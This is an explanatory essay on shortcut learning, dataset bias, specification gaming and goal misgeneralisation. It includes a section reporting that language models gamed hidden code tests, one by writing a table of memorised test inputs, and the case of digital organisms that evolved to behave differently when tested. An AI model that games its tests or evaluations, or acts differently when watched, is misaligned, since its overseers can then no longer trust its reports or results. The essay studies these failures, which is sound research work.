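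Hermann and colleagues also derive this preference mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network's output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's volume and μ is how far its average lies from zero in each class. More predictive features have a larger μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The output is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's volume is more than about 24% higher. The derivation depends on several approximations, so the 24% figure illustrates the trade-off and is not a prediction for real networks.

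The same effect appeared in more realistic pictures, such as those in Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, networks made many more mistakes on birds with the "wrong" background, a much larger increase than for an ideal classifier. Removing patches of background, or its colour, reduced those mistakes.

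This is good evidence that networks use some features more than the statistics of the labels justify, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the learner from that of the data. A background is highly available partly because it fills so much of the picture, which is a property of the data. This is a problem only if the network responds strongly to large areas, so availability depends on both the data and the network.

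### Same data, different loss

Researchers can also test how much the learner contributes to the choice of pattern by keeping the data fixed and changing how the network learns from them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, did this for tasks where the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, so the shortcut adds no information about the label and a learner could reach zero loss without it.

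Their artificial data had 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model in the ordinary way, then tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model got all the training examples right but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

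The explanation lies in the loss. Write f(x) for the model's output and m = y·f(x) for its margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the output moves further onto the correct side. The usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−m))

and it keeps falling as m grows, even after every answer is right. As training continues, the weights therefore approach the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. A weight of 0.1 on the oversized shortcut gives a margin of 1 to the 900 or so examples that it fits, whereas the intended feature would need a weight of 1. The shortcut gets the remaining 100 or so wrong, but the model can correct those by memorising their noise. That doesn't help on new examples, whose noise is different.

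Puli and colleagues then used losses that also penalise overly large margins, which pushes all margins towards the same value. The shortcut increases the margin on the examples it fits and decreases it on the others, so a model that depends on it cannot give every example the same margin. They prove that when there are more examples than input dimensions, as here, a linear model with equal margins uses only the intended feature.

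The change also helped on real tasks. For Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst. It was 70.8% with ordinary training and between 75.9% and 80.5% with four versions of the new loss. These are averages of only two runs, but the new losses also beat ordinary training on photographs of celebrities and on online comments. Here, changing only the loss altered how much networks used a shortcut, as changing the sample did in the pneumonia experiments.

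A linear model failed this test, whereas Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, probably because their data had no noise. The examples they generated contained only the two features. Puli and colleagues attribute another paper's more optimistic result to the same lack of noise in the inputs. Without noise to memorise, a linear model that relies on the shortcut has no way to fit the cases that the shortcut gets wrong.

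### The intended feature may already be there

A network that classifies birds by the background may never have learned to recognise the birds themselves, or it may have learned to but given that information too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the second is often true.

"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" describes an experiment on a network trained as usual on Waterbirds. The network's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and its last layer uses a weighted sum of those features to classify the bird. The earlier layers were frozen, and a new last layer was trained on a small set in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy on the combination the network handled worst rose from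 74.9% to 92.9%. Since the earlier layers hadn't changed, they must already have encoded enough about the birds to make this improvement possible. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the average weights each combination by its frequency in the original training data, where the background is a useful clue.

In another test, a network was trained on Waterbirds using only birds with matching backgrounds. It scored 38.4% in its worst group on ordinary test pictures, but 94% on the same kind of birds against plain grey, so it could still recognise the birds.

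However, the network had already trained on ImageNet and may have gained that ability there. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy image in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom image. When the top image matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a network given a new last layer could classify the bottom image almost as well as a network trained on bottom images alone. When the top image always matched, a new last layer still worked if the bottom showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks. So a strong enough shortcut can keep a network from learning a difficult feature properly.

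Retraining the last layer has limits even where the feature is present. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. On pictures with such conflicting cues, a network trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%, so some of the preference for texture must lie in the earlier layers.

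The repair also needed new information. The balanced set gave the last layer evidence that the background was not what the makers cared about. The original training set contained little such evidence, because only about 5% of its birds had the wrong background. Better data fixed the problem, so there is a fair case for blaming the data. But the small balanced set only changed how the network used what it had already learned, so the original problem was not a lack of information about birds.

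These percentages all come from image and text networks that are small by today's standards, so they are best read as historical results. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models with more parameters than they need are more prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the exceptions. Pretraining on a large collection does not remove the problem by itself. Despite pretraining, the copies of BiT diverged in stress tests, and the robot program in Xing and colleagues' 2025 study took a shortcut. Neither result shows whether the preference for easy features gets weaker as models grow.

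### The PULSE dispute

The question of blame became a public argument in June 2020. PULSE, a program from Duke University, turns a small, blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches the faces that an image generator called StyleGAN can produce for one that would look like the blurred picture if shrunk. When someone gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it returned a picture of a white man. Synced (2020) reported that the psychologist Brad Wyble posted the result on Twitter as a sign of the dangers of bias in AI.

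Yann LeCun, Facebook's AI chief, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". In tweets reproduced by The Gradient, he said that the generator had trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected to the focus on data. In a tutorial quoted by VentureBeat, she said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". She said it is also about society, and that engineers cannot avoid that. LeCun later said he had not meant that data are the only source of bias in general, but he maintained that they were the source in PULSE.

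There was early evidence on both sides. PULSE's developers also blamed the training data, and according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a version trained on more diverse faces matched people's race between 79% and 90% of the time. But the artist Mario Klingemann kept the same data and StyleGAN model and started the search from different random points. He got more varied faces from the same blurred picture, including more that were not white, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

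Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, ran something close to LeCun's Senegal experiment, using cats and dogs instead of people. When 80% of the training pictures were dogs, PULSE turned 80% of cats into dogs and 2% of dogs into cats. When 80% were cats, it turned 98% of dogs into cats and 1% of cats into dogs. LeCun was right that swapping the data reverses the direction of the error.

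The imbalance in the data alone cannot explain the size of the error. Suppose people submit 1,000 blurred pictures with the same mix as the first training set, 800 dogs and 200 cats. At those error rates, 40 of the cats stay cats and 16 dogs become cats, so 56 of the 1,000 results show a cat. That is 5.6% of the output, compared with 20% of the training data.

Jalal and colleagues explain how a reconstruction method can make an imbalance worse. Suppose a picture is so blurred that even the most cat-like version is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it shows a dog is then still at least

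0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A method that always returns the most probable animal will therefore return a dog every time, and this gives it the highest possible accuracy. The researchers propose posterior sampling instead, which draws a result at random according to the probabilities. In the example, it would return a cat for the most cat-like picture a third of the time. In their experiments, it made roughly as many errors on cats as on dogs.

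Sampling preserves the overall share of cats but makes more mistakes, most clearly when the blur removes all information about the animal. Always returning a dog then gets 200 of the 1,000 pictures wrong, all of them cats. Sampling turns about 160 cats into dogs and 160 dogs into cats, so it gets about 320 wrong. A cat is also still more likely to come out wrong than a dog, since sampling gets about 160 of 200 cats wrong compared with 160 of 800 dogs. That remaining gap comes from the mix of animals, while the near-disappearance of cats under PULSE comes from both the mix and the method.

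Gebru's objection was about more than search algorithms, and another result from the same paper gives it some mathematical support. Suppose a program should reconstruct people as members of their own group at the same rate for every group. If the blur makes South Asian and East Asian faces hard to tell apart, the program will sometimes reconstruct an East Asian person as South Asian. This is an error if the two are separate groups, but a success if both belong to a single group of Asian people. The success rate for Asian people as a whole must then be higher than the rate for at least one of the smaller groups, so no method can give all of these groups the same rate. Someone has to decide which groups the program should treat equally, even if the training data is made more representative.

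## Specification gaming, or a high score without the intended result

A system can also fail when nothing is wrong with its data, because its objective is only a proxy for what its makers want. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They compare it to copying another student's homework and getting good marks without learning the material.

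### The Lego block

In one of their examples, from a 2017 project, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. This sounds sensible, because moving the red block from the table to the top of the blue one raises its bottom face from zero to the height of one block, and the arm couldn't earn the reward just by holding the red block in the air.

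The arm learned to flip the red block over, so that its original bottom face pointed upwards, about one block's height above the table. If the blocks were the same size, this earned roughly as much reward as stacking them, and it was much easier than picking up the red block and placing it correctly.

The reward measured the height of the bottom face accurately, so another million attempts would only have confirmed that flipping the block earned a high reward. Flipping fails to stack the block even at the table where the arm learned it, whereas the hospital rule for reading X-rays failed when the hospitals changed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller reward that also requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that conditions like these are easy to miss.

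### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a mathematical definition. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π collects on average. Each policy has two such totals, one for the proxy reward used in training and one for the true reward, which measures what the makers want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

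J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the score and makes the real result worse.

One example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
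| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers its true reward from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A robot that starts by cleaning nothing would raise both rewards by cleaning the attic. A hackable proxy can therefore work well for a while. In several experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

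Some omissions are harmless. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no choice of rooms can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. Ignoring differences in value can be harmless too. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, and the proxy counts every room as 1. Any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so the proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

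Even the harmless omission of the kitchen from the proxy becomes a problem once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. One that cleans the attic on half the days, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every proxy. The average total reward is a weighted sum,

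J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later occasions usually counting for less. Picture the policies as points on a map, and each reward as a tilted plane above the map whose height is J. If the proxy's plane and the true reward's plane tilt in different directions, there is always a small step that climbs one and descends the other. There is no such step only if both planes tilt the same way, so that the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one plane is level, so that its reward is the same for every policy.

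Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because the agent can still vary such a policy slightly in every direction. But the argument fails for a finite list of policies, such as the eight possible choices of rooms. In that case, there is always a useful proxy that cannot be hacked, though it may ignore some of the differences that matter to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition includes pairs of policies that no training process is likely to compare. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would have a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, but nobody expects a robot to find that policy by accident. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard for a safe proxy too restrictive, and argues that a good definition should set a level of true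 reward below which behaviour counts as hacking. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust proxies in general, but it doesn't show which ones a given learner will exploit.

A small experiment suggests that the effort involved matters. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells. A robot could carry the dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty. Over 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that covered dirt scored almost the same on the sensor as an honest policy (24.0 against 23.9), but it removed no dirt, while the honest policy removed 3.6 units on average.

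Yet when Osei trained a network on the sensor's count, its final policy scored 23 but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei notes that covering dirt takes one action, which an agent can easily find at random, while actually cleaning takes a long chain of actions. Image classifiers similarly tend to rely on easily available features. Osei used a single fixed layout for training, so the result shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

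### Flawed rewards and loose environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of them newly written by the researchers involved. It divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the reward may be reasonable but the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge. The two categories overlap.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test of teamwork based on the game StarCraft II, provides an example of specification gaming. A separate learning agent controls each soldier in a small battle. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, describes a version that rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. Instead of killing Protoss units when they could, the agents let the shields recover and then attacked again.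 If a unit had 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it would earn 150 points once, but letting its shield recover and stripping it again would earn another 50 each time. The agents were following the rules of the game, and the mistake was in the designers' choice of reward.

Jakob Foerster recalls a different problem from early experiments without the extra rewards for damage. The scores were going up, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought. The researchers changed how the software handled the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

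Dharna and colleagues admit that they would have classified this case as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead fixed it by subtracting points whenever the built-in player took over. The same behaviour can therefore belong to either category, depending partly on which repair someone chose.

Specification gaming can occur without a reward or a game. Dharna and colleagues also describe CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn one type of image into another and back. In a test on aerial photographs and maps, its loss penalised any difference between the original photograph and the one it rebuilt from the map. A plain map leaves out most of a photograph's detail, so the network learned to hide that detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one case, it rebuilt a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked solid grey. The reconstruction was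 excellent, but the network had not learned the translation its makers wanted.

### Success for one purpose, failure for another

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways to look at the flipped block. Someone designing a learning algorithm wants to know whether it can find behaviour that earns a high reward, so flipping the block, a new way to earn that reward, is a good sign. Someone who wants the blocks stacked sees a failure, which Krakovna and colleagues blame on the specification and not on any flaw in the learning algorithm.

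That diagnosis fits the Lego arm and the boat that circled for points, but an exploit can also lower the score. *AI Finds A Way* also describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play Minecraft, a game in which players use tools to make better tools. A glitch let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without building it, and the agent was rewarded for obtaining the item. But the item was unusable, so the agent couldn't make a pickaxe and collect the larger rewards that followed. The reward was wrong, and an algorithm designer would also be displeased because the agent did a poor job of maximising it.

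### Whether more capable systems game more

The two points of view conflict more sharply as algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss, so a small mistake in the reward can matter more with a stronger algorithm. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. Its recorded success rate was 40%, which was unprecedented, but the researchers discovered that it usually stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. While it hallucinated, monsters changed their appearance at random, and the software recorded a success when one beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more of the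 game.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the idea more systematically in four environments: simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, each paired with a "true" reward that they used only for evaluation, and trained networks of different sizes on the proxies. Depending on the environment, the largest network was between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

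For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, a change the researchers call a phase transition. The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road.

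An example with invented numbers shows why this earned a higher score. Suppose there are 18 cars on the motorway and two waiting to join. If the two merge and everyone drives at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the two stay still and the others drive at 30, two drivers never arrive, but the average rises to (18 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 27.

Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even where optimising the proxy lowered the true reward, so a good correlation before training is little protection. Greater capability did not always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually scored more. The study is good evidence that capability can make gaming worse,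 but its networks were small and the researchers chose the proxies, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often this happens.

More recent results are mixed. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave language models 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. The models could see tests of individual features, while the researchers kept back tests that combined those features. They measured gaming by

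gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. Even the strongest models still had a gap, and giving the models more rounds to improve their programs did not reliably close it and sometimes widened it.

The gap is also an imperfect measure of gaming. One program was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler, which is clearly an exploit. But a model may also fail the hidden tests because it tried to build a coherent program and couldn't, and weaker models presumably fail this way more often.

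*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the older design, because it trained three sizes of the same model with the same data and the same automatic grader. The models had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A panel of stronger models preferred the larger models' answers. But gaming, measured as the share of the grader's newly credited points that the panel rejected, grew at a similar rate at all three sizes during training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less gaming in larger models, though 11.9% remained in the largest model under the best conditions. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, models visibly gamed their tests only above a certain size.

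Much of this disagreement may arise because some exploits score higher than honest success and others do not. Suppose a correct solution earns 10 points and an exploit earns 8. An agent that can solve the task 30% of the time averages 3 points by trying, so it scores higher with the exploit. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time averages 9.5, so it scores higher by solving the task. But if the exploit earns 12, it beats the honest solution however skilful the agent is, and a more skilful agent is more likely to find it. The stopped cars are an example of this, since they raised the average speed above anything that merging could achieve. In SpecBench, a correct program passes every visible test, so an exploit can at best equal its score.

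*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that gamed their reward, switched to solving problems properly, and then often went back to gaming. When given easier problems, one model never went back, but another that solved fewer of them still did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, both models returned to gaming sooner.

Comparing rates of gaming across unrelated models would not settle the matter because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, such models differ in their training, instructions and tasks as well as their size. Comparing closely related models is more informative. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. This suggests that the amount of training against a reward may matter separately from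 size, though it is only one pair of models.

### Move 37

One objection is that "gaming" is only a name for solutions we dislike. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn that this type of move belongs on the third or fourth. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Like the Lego arm, it had found an unexpected way to satisfy its objective, but people now study the move as a creative discovery.

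Krakovna and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum but concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced a well-known list of such cases, calls the category "somewhat vague" and reserves it for clear hacks, not solutions that are just poor.

The two cases differ in whether the system did what people intended, not in whether anyone disliked the result. Move 37 shocked Go players, but AlphaGo's makers wanted it to win, and it won. The researchers with the Lego arm wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and it plainly wasn't there. Bias depends on purpose too, as with the photographs of moles with rulers in them, where the same data were biased for one use and not for another. Both labels can still be right or wrong once the purpose is clear.

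The objection has more force when the purpose is unclear. The definition by Skalse and colleagues compares the proxy with a true reward, but someone has to decide what the true reward is. In the blood-sugar simulation, Pan and colleagues trained networks to minimise the patient's health risk but based the true reward on the cost of treatment, which might be the priority for a patient with little money. The larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive overall. This is one of the five cases in which the true reward fell, but a patient who could afford the insulin might call it a success.

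Dharna and colleagues report a case where the researchers had not settled in advance what would count as success. The researchers wanted to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid robot to walk, and they removed the rule that ended an attempt when the robot fell. The robot immediately dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips, with its feet barely touching the floor. Dharna and colleagues list this as an exploit, which it is if the robot was supposed to walk. But it was a discovery for the researchers' purpose in removing the rule, which was to see what else the robot might do.

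## Failures in which skewed data and a gamed objective meet

Agents and evolved programs also have training data, though nobody labels it. An agent learns from the situations it encounters, and evolutionary search keeps the programs that score best under the conditions a researcher tests them in. If those conditions are unusual, a program can score well by relying on what is unusual about them. Such a failure involves both a skewed sample and a score, so it helps to ask separately what the skew was, what the score measured and what the system did.

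### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many as they like.

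Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 game levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers placed the coin at random in new levels, the agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The reward measured whether an agent got the coin, but the coin's position was skewed in the training levels, and the agents had learned to run right.

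Some agents still hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may come from learning to avoid monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. The coin may still have had a little influence, because Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed it less often than a policy that ignored it completely would.

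When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the new levels, and raising that share helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find a coin placed anywhere in a new level.

If the coin is moved in a few training levels, an agent that seeks it can earn more reward than one that just runs right. Suppose both agents finish all 1,000 training levels. When the coin is always at the end, each earns 10 points a level, or 10,000 in total. If the coin is moved in 20 of the levels, and the agent that runs right hits it by accident in 10 of them, that agent earns 9,900 points, while the one that seeks the coin still earns 10,000.

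A little variety in the training data is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

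In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice came from the agent's inductive bias and was a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

### What the agent was pursuing

The CoinRun agent's behaviour only partly fitted a goal of reaching the end of the level. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The actor used these estimates to improve. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no clear difference to them.

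Langosco and colleagues then let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor following that estimate would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept running right all 114 times it got that far, which means the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

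Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation avoids claims about what an agent wants. They call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal. Goal misgeneralisation then occurs when three things are true in a new setting:

- the system is capable of achieving the intended goal
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal
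- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal

Under one provisional definition, a system is capable of a task if people could tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training it from scratch.

One of their examples shows why they require capability. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and it could often follow a partner bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of ability. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully from one penalty to the next. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

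Langosco and colleagues use a stricter, mathematical test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. For a path τ through a grid, they calculate p_agent(τ), the probability that something heading for a particular square would take that path, averaged over the possible squares. They also calculate p_device(τ), the corresponding probability for something that only reacts to what is directly in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and, on average,

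p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The researchers tested this on artificial paths by comparing the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, where a smaller number means a more probable path. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position, the numbers were 14.1 for goal-directed behaviour and 30 for the device, so the behaviour was clearly goal-directed. For paths that wandered until they happened to meet a memorised route, the numbers were 72 and 69, which favours the device. The researchers warn that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

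### Why the reward was not at fault

The CoinRun reward measured the right thing in every level, including those where the agent failed. An agent that ran past the coin got no reward. The Lego arm, by contrast, was rewarded for flipping the block wherever it did so. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in goal misgeneralisation as correct but underspecified, meaning that more than one goal fits it.

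The problem was in the levels, because the coin was always at the end of the level in training and was there much less often in the test. This difference matches the definition of dataset bias, though Krakovna and colleagues would also call it a badly specified task. The agent did not game its objective in training, since it collected the coin as intended.

Shah and colleagues also apply their term to ordinary image classifiers. They suggest that the pneumonia network Zech and colleagues studied can be seen as pursuing the goal of identifying the hospital. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious because they think failures of ability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning.

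The definition of capability offers one way to separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of their Waterbirds network, which counts as quick tuning, so the network was capable of recognising the birds even while it relied on the background. But a new last layer didn't help the networks that had never learned to tell cars from trucks well. Those networks lacked the ability, so by this definition they did not misgeneralise a goal, even though they too learned from skewed pictures.

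### Agents that change their own data

Some of Shah and colleagues' other examples differ more from the tank photographs because the agent's own actions determine what it sees. In one game, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was useful.

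The researchers then let the game run for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields afterwards, and it ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training had contained the evidence needed to do better, since apples brought points and shields never did, but an agent that overvalued shields could still score well in 25 steps. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem, because the agent then had experience of playing after the monsters were gone.

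Another agent earned its reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it was so clumsy that ten trees were usually standing, and chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilful, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

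Early in training, this agent was too incompetent to deplete the forest, so it never experienced what happens when trees are scarce. As it improved, it made them scarce. The distribution shift came from the agent learning to score well, not from anyone collecting a skewed sample of forests. The reward still measured what the researchers wanted, since chopping sustainably earned the most in the long run.

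### Networks that ignored their food

Evolutionary search can also exploit a pattern in how researchers present a task. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. Each network encountered objects such as apples and mushrooms several times, and was rewarded for eating edible ones and punished for eating poisonous ones. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so that the networks could not inherit the answers.

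Some of the best networks had hardly any connections and ignored most of the information about the mushrooms. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by reversing its most recent reward, which meant eating one item and refusing the next. With 20 alternating items, a network that starts correctly gets all 20 right without learning anything about mushrooms. If the order is random and half the items are poisonous, the same rule gets about 10 right.

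The networks were scored on eating correctly, and they achieved the score by alternating between eating and not eating, which matched the regular order of the sample. Lehman and colleagues describe this as exploiting an unintended pattern in the data, but they include it in a section about fitness measures that fail to capture what researchers want. Both descriptions seem fair. It was specification gaming because the networks achieved the score without the learning that the researchers wanted to study. It was also dataset bias because the strategy worked only with a regular order, and randomising the order fixed the problem without changing what counted as a correct answer.

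Better data alone would not have fixed a second experiment in the same collection. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

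Ofria discovered he had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to respond to those inputs by not replicating, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. He changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

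The unvarying inputs were a skewed sample, and making them representative removed the exploit that depended on them. It could not remove the other exploit, which worked because each mutant was tested only once. Ofria stopped that one by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### The circuit that became a radio

The laboratory can be the skewed sample. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, an electronic circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen asks whether this should count as dataset bias, with the laboratory as the dataset.

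There is a good case for saying yes. The score measured whether the output oscillated, and the circuit's output did. But the tests were skewed because they took place near working computers. A circuit that depends on signals from those computers should stop oscillating in a room without them, much as the networks trained on one group of hospitals did worse elsewhere.

An engineer who wanted a circuit that generates its own signal would call it a failure even in the laboratory. The test rewarded a received signal as much as a generated one, so this failure is specification gaming. If the engineer only wanted an oscillating output from any source, the circuit worked as intended in the laboratory, and dataset bias is the better description.

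Branwen's list contains a similar case, though its source is a comment on a discussion site. A genetic algorithm meant to produce an image classifier found one that used timing to work out where each image was stored on the hard drive, and the location revealed the label. Branwen lists this among failures of the reward, but it could equally be called label leakage.

### From people's preferences to a score

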